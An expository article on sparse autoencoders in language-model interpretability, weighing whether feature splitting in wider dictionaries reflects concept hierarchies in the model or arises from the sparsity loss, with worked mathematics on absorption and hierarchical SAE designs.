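# Is feature splitting in larger dictionaries evidence of hierarchical concepts in models?

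## Dictionaries, width and feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a larger model's internal activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to turn activations into units that a person can read. They choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary often has several narrow units where a smaller one had a single broad unit, a pattern called feature splitting. In one well-known case, a unit for San Francisco split into eleven more specific ones.

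Feature splitting resembles the branching of a taxonomy, so it may reflect a hierarchy in the model, with general concepts above specific ones. But the dictionary's training objective might produce the same pattern even if the model has no hierarchy. Deciding between these explanations requires some definitions and a little mathematics.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The individual numbers (the "neurons") are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

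SAE work starts from a different guess, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector on input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly the input has that property, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The sum may run over more concepts than the vector has dimensions. The directions cannot then all stand at right angles, but a high-dimensional space has room for very many that nearly do, and the overlaps do limited harm if few concepts are present at once. Researchers call this crowding superposition. It is the reason for giving a dictionary more units than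 the activation vector has entries.

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ when it fires. The number of latents is the width of the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used:

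$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match. A second common design, the TopK SAE, omits the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. In both designs, a few latents have to account for each activation vector. The average number of latents active on one input is the L0.

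Width and L0 are separate settings, which matters for splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as width increased, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The average latent fires on about 4.6 percent of tokens in the narrowest dictionary and about 0.045 percent in the widest. This average rate is L0 divided by width, so at a steady L0, wider dictionaries have more selective latents on average, whatever the model contains.

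### Latents and features

Early papers use "feature" for the units of the dictionary as well as for whatever those units are supposed to reveal. It is safer to keep two words. A latent belongs to the dictionary. A feature is a property that the studied model itself represents, whether or not any latent captures it. (The name "feature splitting" is older than this usage. Strictly, it is latents that split.)

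A dictionary's latents can miss some of a model's features, and can also combine several features into one latent. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their widest dictionary, so the model probably has features that no latent captures. To illustrate combining, Leask and colleagues imagine a network with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with nine latents could devote one to each combination of colour and shape. It would then rebuild a blue square with one active latent instead of two, although the network has no "blue square" feature.

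Finding a latent therefore shows that a direction helps to reconstruct activations sparsely. Further tests are needed to establish whether the model has a matching feature and uses it. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can predict the property from the activations better than chance. At the highest, the account predicts internal and behavioural changes that were not used to fit it. A readable latent alone supports only the lower levels.

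### Splitting in two models

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting after training SAEs of several widths on a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. One of their examples is base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 512, a single latent seems to fire on all tokens of base64 strings. At width 4,096, three latents together seem to cover the same tokens. One prefers letters, another prefers digits, and the third fires on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. The third latent's rule was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responds to a token that decodes to six spaces in a row. At width 16,384, there are many more base64 latents.

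The three latents differ in their effects as well as in when they fire. The digit latent gives much less support to another digit as the next token. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another. The split therefore tracks a real regularity, but hardly a taxonomic one. "Letter" and "digit" describe the token, whereas "encoded text" describes the string around it, so the three latents are not parallel subtypes of one category, as dog breeds are. In a cluster of latents for mathematics and physics prose, the same paper reports a refinement "more complex than a tree", in which latents at one width both split and merge at the next.

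The second example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with widths of 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M). One "San Francisco" latent at 1M becomes two at 4M and eleven at 34M. The widths somewhat overstate the difference in size between the dictionaries, because about 65 percent of the latents in the largest one never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million live latents.

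Other new latents don't come from splitting older ones. The 4M and 34M dictionaries contain a group of earthquake latents, but the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary are unrelated to earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues also found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the wider a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. Widening a dictionary thus both splits old latents and adds new ones, so a count of specific latents in a wide dictionary includes both kinds.

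### Matching latents across widths

To say that one latent "became" eleven requires a rule. Researchers train each dictionary separately, and nothing in the training ties a latent in one to a latent in another. The usual rule compares decoder vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

For every latent in the wider dictionary, Leask and colleagues take the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They treat the latent as a version of an existing one if this value is above a threshold, and as novel if it is below. After exploratory analysis, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some evidence supports the GPT-2 threshold. When the researchers added latents from the wider dictionary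 to the smaller one, those under 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, whereas closer matches tended to make it worse because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. One clearly novel latent is for the phrase "make sure" at width 1,536, whose nearest neighbours at width 768 have a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

Still, similarity is continuous, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. For example, a child vector made of equal parts of the parent's direction and a perpendicular direction for its more specific content has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, which barely counts as a match. With slightly more of the specific content, the same child would count as novel.

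The other rule compares when latents fire and how strongly. For each pair, Bricken and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of the two activations over the tokens on which the first latent fires, repeat this for the tokens on which the second fires, and keep the larger value. They link pairs that score above roughly 0.4, a threshold chosen to keep the graph legible. Restricting the tokens makes sense because a narrow latent that fires on a small share of a broad latent's tokens would otherwise score low. But keeping only the larger value discards the information about which latent contains the other. The cosine similarity of decoder vectors is also symmetric, so both rules identify related latents without showing which is the parent. Researchers usually assume that the parent is the latent from the narrower dictionary.

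The rules mostly agree where matches are close. For GPT-2 dictionaries of widths 768 and 1,536, Leask and colleagues report an R² of 0.87 between decoder similarity and activation similarity, among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Weak matches are less reliable, and even two dictionaries of the same width do not match perfectly. Shi and colleagues describe a control from the same paper in which two SAEs of width 3,072 differed only in their random starting point. Of the latents in the first SAE, 94 percent had a counterpart in the second with a cosine of at least 0.7.

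Researchers can look for splitting inside a single dictionary if they name the concept in advance. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) train a simple classifier for a concept such as "starts with L" on the best $k$ latents and check whether allowing one more latent markedly improves it. It does for L, because one latent fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lowercase l. They consider this kind of split mostly harmless because both latents are still easy to identify.

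Feature absorption is a less benign failure, in which a general latent does not fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires and also carries the general part. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary that Chanin and colleagues examined, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on the word "short". A latent for that word fires instead and supplies the "starts with S" direction along with its own.

### What a hierarchy is and where it may lie

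"Hierarchy" here means set inclusion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs, and one concept lies below another when its set lies inside the other's. Every labrador input is a dog input, so dog is the parent and labrador is the child. The corresponding condition on latents is activation implication, which means that the parent latent is active whenever the child latent is. Absorption breaks this condition even if the model's own features satisfy it.

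Concepts can include other concepts without forming a tree, in which each concept has at most one parent. For example, a guide dog is both a dog and a working animal, and neither of those categories contains the other.

Zhang and colleagues also put splitting into set notation. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad latent fires and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for its successors, then

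$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

By this definition, the pieces automatically lie inside the whole, up to the error in the approximation. If the dog inputs were split by whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words, both halves would also lie inside "dog". Finding narrow latents nested inside an older, broad one therefore leaves open whether the model represents both the whole and these particular pieces.

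The claim that a model has a hierarchy is ambiguous, because the hierarchy may be in the training text, the geometry of the activations, or the model's computation.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how often words appear near each other in text and compared this with their distance in WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations. Co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words. Ordinary text therefore reflects some of the taxonomy even before a model is trained on it.

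That trace is enough to shape the geometry. Nava and Wyart prove that, if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance on a regular tree, the main axes of vectors built from co-occurrence are ordered from coarse distinctions to fine ones. In a tree of plants and animals, the first axis varies only with depth, the next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found the pattern in word2vec, an older method that does little more than compress such statistics into word vectors, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words. The proof leaves out noise, the main tests use small binary trees, and researchers usually train SAEs on mid-layer activations rather than output-word vectors. Even so, the result shows that hierarchical geometry does not require any mechanism in the model for handling hierarchies.

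Testing whether a hierarchy can be read from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses it, which needs a separate test. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted linear maps from a child's activation to its parent, as from Tokyo to Japan, in four language models. They then measured how often the resulting directions identify the right parent, and how often editing the activation along them makes the model prefer a different parent. On organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.90 on the first measure and 0.65 on the second, while Qwen3 14B scores 0.80 and 0.12. In Qwen, then, the directions usually identify the right parent, but editing along them seldom changes the model's answer. Qwen may use other directions for the same purpose, so the low score does not prove that its computation ignores the hierarchy.

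An SAE is trained only on a model's activations, so feature splitting is most directly evidence about the geometry of those activations. Treating it as evidence of hierarchy in the text or in the model's computation requires further argument. The hierarchy may also exist only in the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic clusters whose labels contained no parent-child relations, and nested groups of latents still appeared. They attribute this to how the encoders set the boundaries between a latent firing and not firing.

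### What counts as evidence

Suppose that a model with a concept hierarchy would usually give rise to splitting. It does not follow that splitting is evidence of a hierarchy, because a model without one might give rise to it just as often. An observation favours a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another:

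$$K = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_0)}$$

Here $E$ is the observed splitting, $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the model holds the concepts in question in a hierarchy, and $H_0$ is the hypothesis that it does not. The splitting is evidence for a hierarchy if $K$ is above 1, evidence against one if $K$ is below 1, and uninformative if $K$ is exactly 1, however striking it looks. $K$ does not measure how plausible a hierarchy was to begin with. Multiplying the prior odds by $K$ gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

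The main difficulty in treating feature splitting as evidence of hierarchy is knowing how often it occurs without hierarchy. Shi and colleagues point out that a finer set of latents may reflect structure in the model or may merely score better on the dictionary's objective, since splitting latents can improve that score even when the data have no finer structure. Estimating how often that happens requires a null control, in which the same dictionary training is run on data or a model known to lack the hierarchy.

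$K$ also depends on how much detail $E$ includes. Many kinds of model could satisfy a loose description such as "some latents split as width grows". A description such as "the dog latent splits into breeds, and a dog latent still fires on every breed in the wider dictionary" is much harder to satisfy, and its Bayes factor may be quite different.

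## The view that splitting reveals a concept hierarchy

Some researchers think feature splitting reveals a hierarchy of concepts already in the model, and that a wider dictionary has room for more of its lower levels. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) states this view most plainly, calling splitting "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model". Earlier papers had often treated splitting as an obstacle to finding one correct set of units.

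### Directions, names and refinement

The first evidence for this view is the directions of the new latents. For example, the eleven successors of the San Francisco latent point in directions close to the original. A hierarchy would explain this, because if a model represents a labrador as "dog" plus something extra, and a poodle as "dog" plus something else, then latents for both breeds should lie near the dog direction. More generally, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents that fire together also cluster in space, far more than they would if their geometry were random.

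The new latents also tend to have sensible names. Luo and colleagues give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks. There are far more arbitrary ways to divide a punctuation latent's inputs than recognisable ones, so a recognisable split suggests that the model itself draws these distinctions. This is good evidence that the model has the child features but weaker evidence that it has the parent, because a model with separate features for commas and periods, and none for punctuation in general, could produce the same split.

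The last argument for this view is that wider dictionaries refine the groupings of narrower ones. If widening a dictionary uncovers successive levels of a tree, each increase in width should subdivide the existing groups without reshuffling them. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole passage. The passages were abstracts of scientific papers, about 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning. For each field, the main dictionaries were three TopK SAEs with widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 and 16, 32 and 64 active latents, respectively.

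Some splits look like clear cases of refinement. All three astrophysics dictionaries have a latent for periodicity, and the widest adds one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a kind of active galaxy. Other apparent splits may only reflect similar spelling. In the widest dictionary, the latents whose closest match is "luminous blue variables" include one for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models and one for Lyman break galaxies. These subjects have little in common, and the researchers suspect that the similar acronyms (LBV, LTB and LBG) caused these matches.

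O'Neill and colleagues checked this more systematically, with mixed results. They traced latents from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, once directly and once through the middle one. In a clean tree, both routes would lead to the same latents. Some sets matched perfectly, but the vast majority of these had three latents or fewer. For the rest, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 0.6. The number of active latents also rose with dictionary width, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the results do not fit a simple picture of groups dividing neatly into subgroups.

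### Feature families in text embeddings

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for hierarchy inside a single dictionary and found what they call feature families. Each family consists of a broad parent latent and several narrower latents that tend to fire with it. A workshop version of the work, *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), describes the families as "distinct hierarchical clusters of related semantic concepts".

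Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping a parent feature active alongside its child can raise the sparsity penalty. If both fire anyway, the parent presumably contributes something to the reconstruction that the child does not.

To build the families, O'Neill and colleagues kept only latents whose automatically written labels predicted their firing well. They then counted how often each pair fired on the same abstract:

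$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} A_{jk}, \qquad C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

$A_{ik}$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires on abstract $k$ and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is the number of abstracts where latent $i$ fires, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised value is essentially the share of latent $i$'s abstracts where latent $j$ also fires. After dropping values below 0.1, the researchers built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that can connect the latents without forming a loop. They pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one and identified the families from the top down. Then they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families.

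The median family has five to seven latents, depending on the dictionary. Between 23 and 41 percent of latents belong to a family that passes the paper's test of coherence, in which GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the members. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.73 and 0.86, and the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was between 0.59 and 0.76. Many families therefore have a common theme that can be described, though the researchers judged the low-scoring ones to be mostly spurious.

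Zhang and colleagues define a family only by which features fire together, so a family's features may share a theme without forming a hierarchy. Better evidence of a hierarchy is that children fire with their parent but seldom with one another. In astrophysics, parent-child pairs fired together 7 to 12 times as often as pairs of children. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, and at the lower end a family is hard to distinguish from a loose cluster of related topics.

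The procedure also builds in some of the structure it appears to reveal. A spanning tree has no loops by definition, and the direction of each link comes from frequency alone. A link can survive when two latents share only a tenth of one latent's abstracts, which can be far too little overlap for activation implication. When O'Neill and colleagues looked for clusters in the decoder vectors instead, they found no meaningful ones, which counts somewhat against the argument from directions.

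One result suggests that the families are more than an artifact of a single training run. The astrophysics dictionary has a "machine learning" family of eight latents, and the researchers matched each to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary trained on machine-learning abstracts. The average cosine similarity was only 0.59, but the labels of the matched latents predicted the firing of the originals almost as well as the original labels did. However, some pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 had little in common beyond wording, such as "substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "subgraphs and their representations".

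### A forest built during training

Luo and colleagues made the hierarchy part of the training. Their Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder (HSAE) consists of four SAEs trained together, with widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Each one reconstructs the whole activation vector on its own, with about 50 active latents. The main experiments used 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

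Every 5,000 steps, each latent's parent becomes the latent in the next narrower SAE with the most similar encoder vector, except that the 20 percent of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. The links stay fixed between updates while ordinary training changes the latents, so the tree and the latents adapt to each other.

A structural constraint pulls parents and children into line. Write $f_{\ell,i}(h)$ for what latent $i$ at level $\ell$ adds to the reconstruction, which is its activation times its decoder vector, and $\mathcal{C}_{\ell,i}$ for the set of its children. The constraint adds this term to the loss for each parent, with a weight of 0.01:

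$$\Big\lVert f_{\ell,i}(h) - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_{\ell,i}} f_{\ell+1,j}(h) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The term is zero when the parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's. On an input with a labrador and no other dog, the labrador latent would therefore have to supply everything that the dog latent supplies one level up. Training also randomly replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, at a rate of 5 percent, while the narrower SAE is rebuilding the activation, so the two have to be roughly interchangeable.

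The resulting trees are easy to read. In one, a broad latent for time has children for daily and longer timescales. The daily latent has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as the morning.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained SAEs of the same widths separately and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule. The table gives the HSAE's result first and the separate SAEs' result second. "Mismatches" counts how often a parent fires when none of its children do, or doesn't fire when at least one does.

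| Activations | Parent active, given child | Child active, given parent | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

The HSAE does better on every measure, but its loss rewards agreement between parents and children, so this mainly shows that the training worked. The separate SAEs are more informative about the model because they were not trained to form a tree. At layer 13, the parent was still active in 66 percent of the cases where the child was, while an average latent, even in the narrowest SAE, fires on only about 2.4 percent of tokens. The 66 percent figure is probably the paper's best evidence for the hierarchical view,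 but it lacks a null control. The linking rule picks latents with similar encoder vectors, and such latents tend to fire on the same inputs whether or not one concept includes the other.

The values in the first column are also below the 1 that activation implication would require. The HSAE's parents do not fire in 20 to 25 percent of the cases where a child fires in Gemma, and in about 65 percent in Qwen. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining misalignments may come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

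An automated evaluation gave further support. Qwen3-Max, a language model, judged text examples for 5,000 linked pairs and identified a parent-child relationship more often in the HSAE than among the separate SAEs. But it was prompted only to judge whether either concept was a more specific version of the other, so a "yes" does not confirm that the assigned parent was the more general one.

Adding the tree barely affected reconstruction. At width 16,384, the HSAE explained 71.0 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 71.2 percent for the separate SAE. The HSAE also had less absorption, as do Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing width. The reconstruction result shows that the activations can be reconstructed about as well under mild pressure towards a tree. A structure alien to the activations might have done more damage, but the researchers chose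 the strength of the constraint and the perturbation to preserve reconstruction, and stronger settings eventually made it worse.

Luo and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree. Limiting each parent to two children raised the mismatches from 21.3 to 22.8, and they infer from this that concepts in language models naturally branch more than two ways. Giving every latent a parent raised the mismatches to 24.0. Removing the structural constraint had a much larger effect, raising them to 29.7.

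### Sub-dictionaries behind a gate

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, also believe that models organise concepts hierarchically, but they consider splitting a flaw of ordinary SAEs. They argue that a flat dictionary does not account for the hierarchy and spreads a general concept over many specific latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the problem similarly and presents a later design that assigns parent-child pairs during training. One can therefore believe that the hierarchy is real without believing that every split reflects it accurately.

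The design of Muchane and colleagues, the H-SAE, follows earlier work by two of them on the geometry of hierarchical concepts, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis among dogs. A TopK SAE forms the top level. Each of its latents has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that latent is active:

$$\hat h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_1^j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} h\big) \Big)$$

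The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The subscript 1 means the small SAE keeps only one active sub-latent. A sub-latent in the H-SAE adds detail to its parent, whereas a child in the HSAE of Luo and colleagues helps replace its parent. The loss also penalises the error left by the top level alone, so parents have to be useful on their own as well as switch on their sub-latents.

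Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 sub-latents per parent, it matched a standard SAE that required four times as much computation.

The gains in interpretability were more moderate. On a first-letter test, absorption was lower in the H-SAE than in the standard SAE and rose more slowly with width. In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. This suggests the top-level latents are more general, but hierarchy may not be the only cause, because the H-SAE's loss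 also includes a penalty meant to discourage duplicate top-level latents and the standard SAE's does not.

The sub-latents often look plausible, but some are not kinds of their parent concept. A "marriage" latent has sub-latents for divorce and engagement, though divorce is not a kind of marriage. A "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford, which is a place within the Bay Area. The gate lets a sub-latent fire only with its parent, whatever the sub-latent represents, so this firing pattern is not evidence of a concept hierarchy. Whether such trees match real taxonomies needs separate evaluation, which is the subject of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026).

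### From better reconstruction to real hierarchy

Muchane and colleagues conclude that exploiting the hierarchical structure of meaning improves the trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability. They grant that better reconstruction alone would prove little, because many changes to a dictionary improve reconstruction but make the latents harder to read. But the H-SAE's extra capacity is tightly restricted, since sub-latents can act only under their own parent, one at a time, and within a few dimensions. If the activations did not group specific concepts under general ones, this restricted capacity should help much less. Since it helped a great deal, the restrictions probably fit how the model arranges its concepts.

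The comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. With 32 active parents, the H-SAE can also use up to 32 sub-latents, while the standard SAE has only its 32 latents. A version with 16,000 parents and 16 sub-latents per parent also has about 256,000 more directions to choose from. These additions alone should improve reconstruction. A fairer baseline would match the number of active latents and the total dictionary size.

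Even if an H-SAE beat a flat SAE in a fair comparison, the reason might not be a hierarchy in the model. Leask and colleagues' imaginary network of three colours and three shapes has no hierarchy, yet an H-SAE with one active parent could use the colours as parents and give each one three shapes as sub-latents. It would reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, which a flat SAE with three latents, one active at a time, could not do. An H-SAE with shapes as parents and colours as sub-latents would do just as well. An H-SAE produces a tree because its architecture requires one, and in this example the tree is a useful code even though the network has no hierarchy.

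Muchane and colleagues also put the H-SAE's reconstructed activations back into Gemma and found that they harmed its predictions less than the standard SAE's did. This shows that the H-SAE preserves more of the information that later layers need. But those layers receive only the sum of the latents' contributions, so any other set of latents with the same sum would have the same effect. The test therefore cannot show whether the model uses the parent and the child as separate parts.

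A related experiment on images shows that gated dictionaries can recover a real hierarchy. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) adapted the design and tested it on synthetic kitchen scenes with a known two-level structure, in which ingredients such as apples have variants such as red apples. They trained a classifier on the dictionary's discovered concepts and scored it against the true labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, although these averages exclude discovered concepts that matched no known concept well enough. This is evidence that the method often finds a hierarchy when one exists. Hill and colleagues did not test it on scenes whose ingredients have no variants, so the experiment does not show how often the method finds convincing sub-concepts where none exist.

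## The view that the training objective produces splitting

Splitting may instead come from the dictionary's training loss. The loss penalises activity, and one specific latent often incurs a smaller penalty than several general ones firing together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces this idea to Demian Till, who argued in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The argument applies to any features that often occur together, whether or not they form a hierarchy.

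### Why a combination costs less than its parts

Suppose that a model represents "dog" by a unit vector $f_1$, and whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs by a unit vector $f_2$ at right angles to it. On a labrador input both features have strength 1, so the activation contains $f_1 + f_2$. A dictionary could rebuild this with two latents, one for each direction, and the L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) would be $1 + 1 = 2$. Or it could use one latent whose decoder vector points along the sum:

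$$f_1 + f_2 = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The fraction is a unit vector, so this latent's activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is exact either way, but the single latent lowers the L1 penalty by 29 percent and reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1.

This is the triangle inequality, the rule that the straight line between two points is shorter than any detour. The reduction in the penalty grows with the number of features. Four features at right angles incur a penalty of 4 separately and 2 together. The reduction is smaller when the features point in similar directions. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 incur a penalty of 2 separately and 1.73 together, a reduction of only 13 percent.

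This arithmetic does not depend on a labrador being a kind of dog. In Leask and colleagues' imaginary network of colours and shapes, a "blue square" latent saves exactly as much. Combinations of independent features take up more of the dictionary, though. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each has its own, but 100 if every pairing does. Only a wide dictionary has room for the pairings, so a "square" latent could give way to "blue square", "red square" and so on as width increases. The new latents would have readable names, fire only on squares, and have a cosine of 0.71 with the old latent, and in these respects they would look like the children of a general concept.

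They would also be equally good children of "blue" and "red". A latent with two parents therefore suggests that the dictionary has combined features that cut across each other, because in a taxonomy it would have only one parent. Methods that assign each latent a single parent, such as Luo and colleagues', hide this evidence.

When width is limited, latents for combinations also compete with latents for features the dictionary has not yet captured. Under the original loss with $\lambda = 0.2$, adding a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.81 on each input where that feature occurs. Adding a latent for a combination of two features already in the dictionary lowers it by only about 0.107 on each input where they occur together. The combination is the better use of a latent if it is more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature. Concepts in text differ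 in frequency by far more than that, so a dictionary could plausibly split common concepts many times while still missing rare ones.

### From parent and child to absorption

Parent and child features, such as dog and labrador, are a special case because the child never occurs without the parent. The sparser code uses one latent for dogs that are not labradors and another for labradors, which can represent the sum $f_1 + f_2$. That is the same number of latents as in a dictionary with one latent per feature, so this effect, called absorption, can happen without any increase in width.

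Chanin and colleagues show this with a family of dictionaries that runs from no absorption to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree. The encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$ are

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

with no biases. As $\delta$ rises, the labrador latent's decoder vector takes on more of the dog direction, and the dog latent's encoder subtracts more when the labrador feature is present.

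If the input contains some other dog, then $h = f_1$. The dog latent fires at 1, the labrador latent stays silent, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. If it contains a labrador, then $h = f_1 + f_2$. The dog latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the labrador latent at 1, which gives

$$\hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

If neither feature is present, neither latent fires. The reconstruction is thus exact for every value of $\delta$, and only the penalty changes. Writing $p_{10}$ for the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ for the probability of both, the expected L1 penalty is

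$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

Suppose 5 percent of inputs contain a labrador and 15 percent contain a dog of another breed. The penalty is 0.25 without absorption and 0.20 with full absorption.

One might suspect a trick of scaling, because $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ rises, but the saving survives under the norm-weighted penalty of Templeton and colleagues. The length of $d_2$ is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the expected penalty becomes

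$$p_{10} + p_{11}\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

The bracket still falls throughout, since its derivative, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is always negative.

| $\delta$ | Dog latent's activation on a labrador | Plain L1 penalty | Norm-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.221 |

With norm weighting, the total sparsity penalty falls by about 12 percent instead of 20 percent. On labrador inputs alone, it falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, as in the earlier example, because the fully absorbed labrador latent is the combined latent.

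In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same sum for latents of unit length and extend the argument to TopK SAEs. With full absorption, a labrador activates one latent instead of two, which frees one of the $k$ slots on that input for another latent. Partial absorption frees no slot, so a TopK dictionary benefits only once absorption is complete, whereas an L1 dictionary benefits from each increase in absorption.

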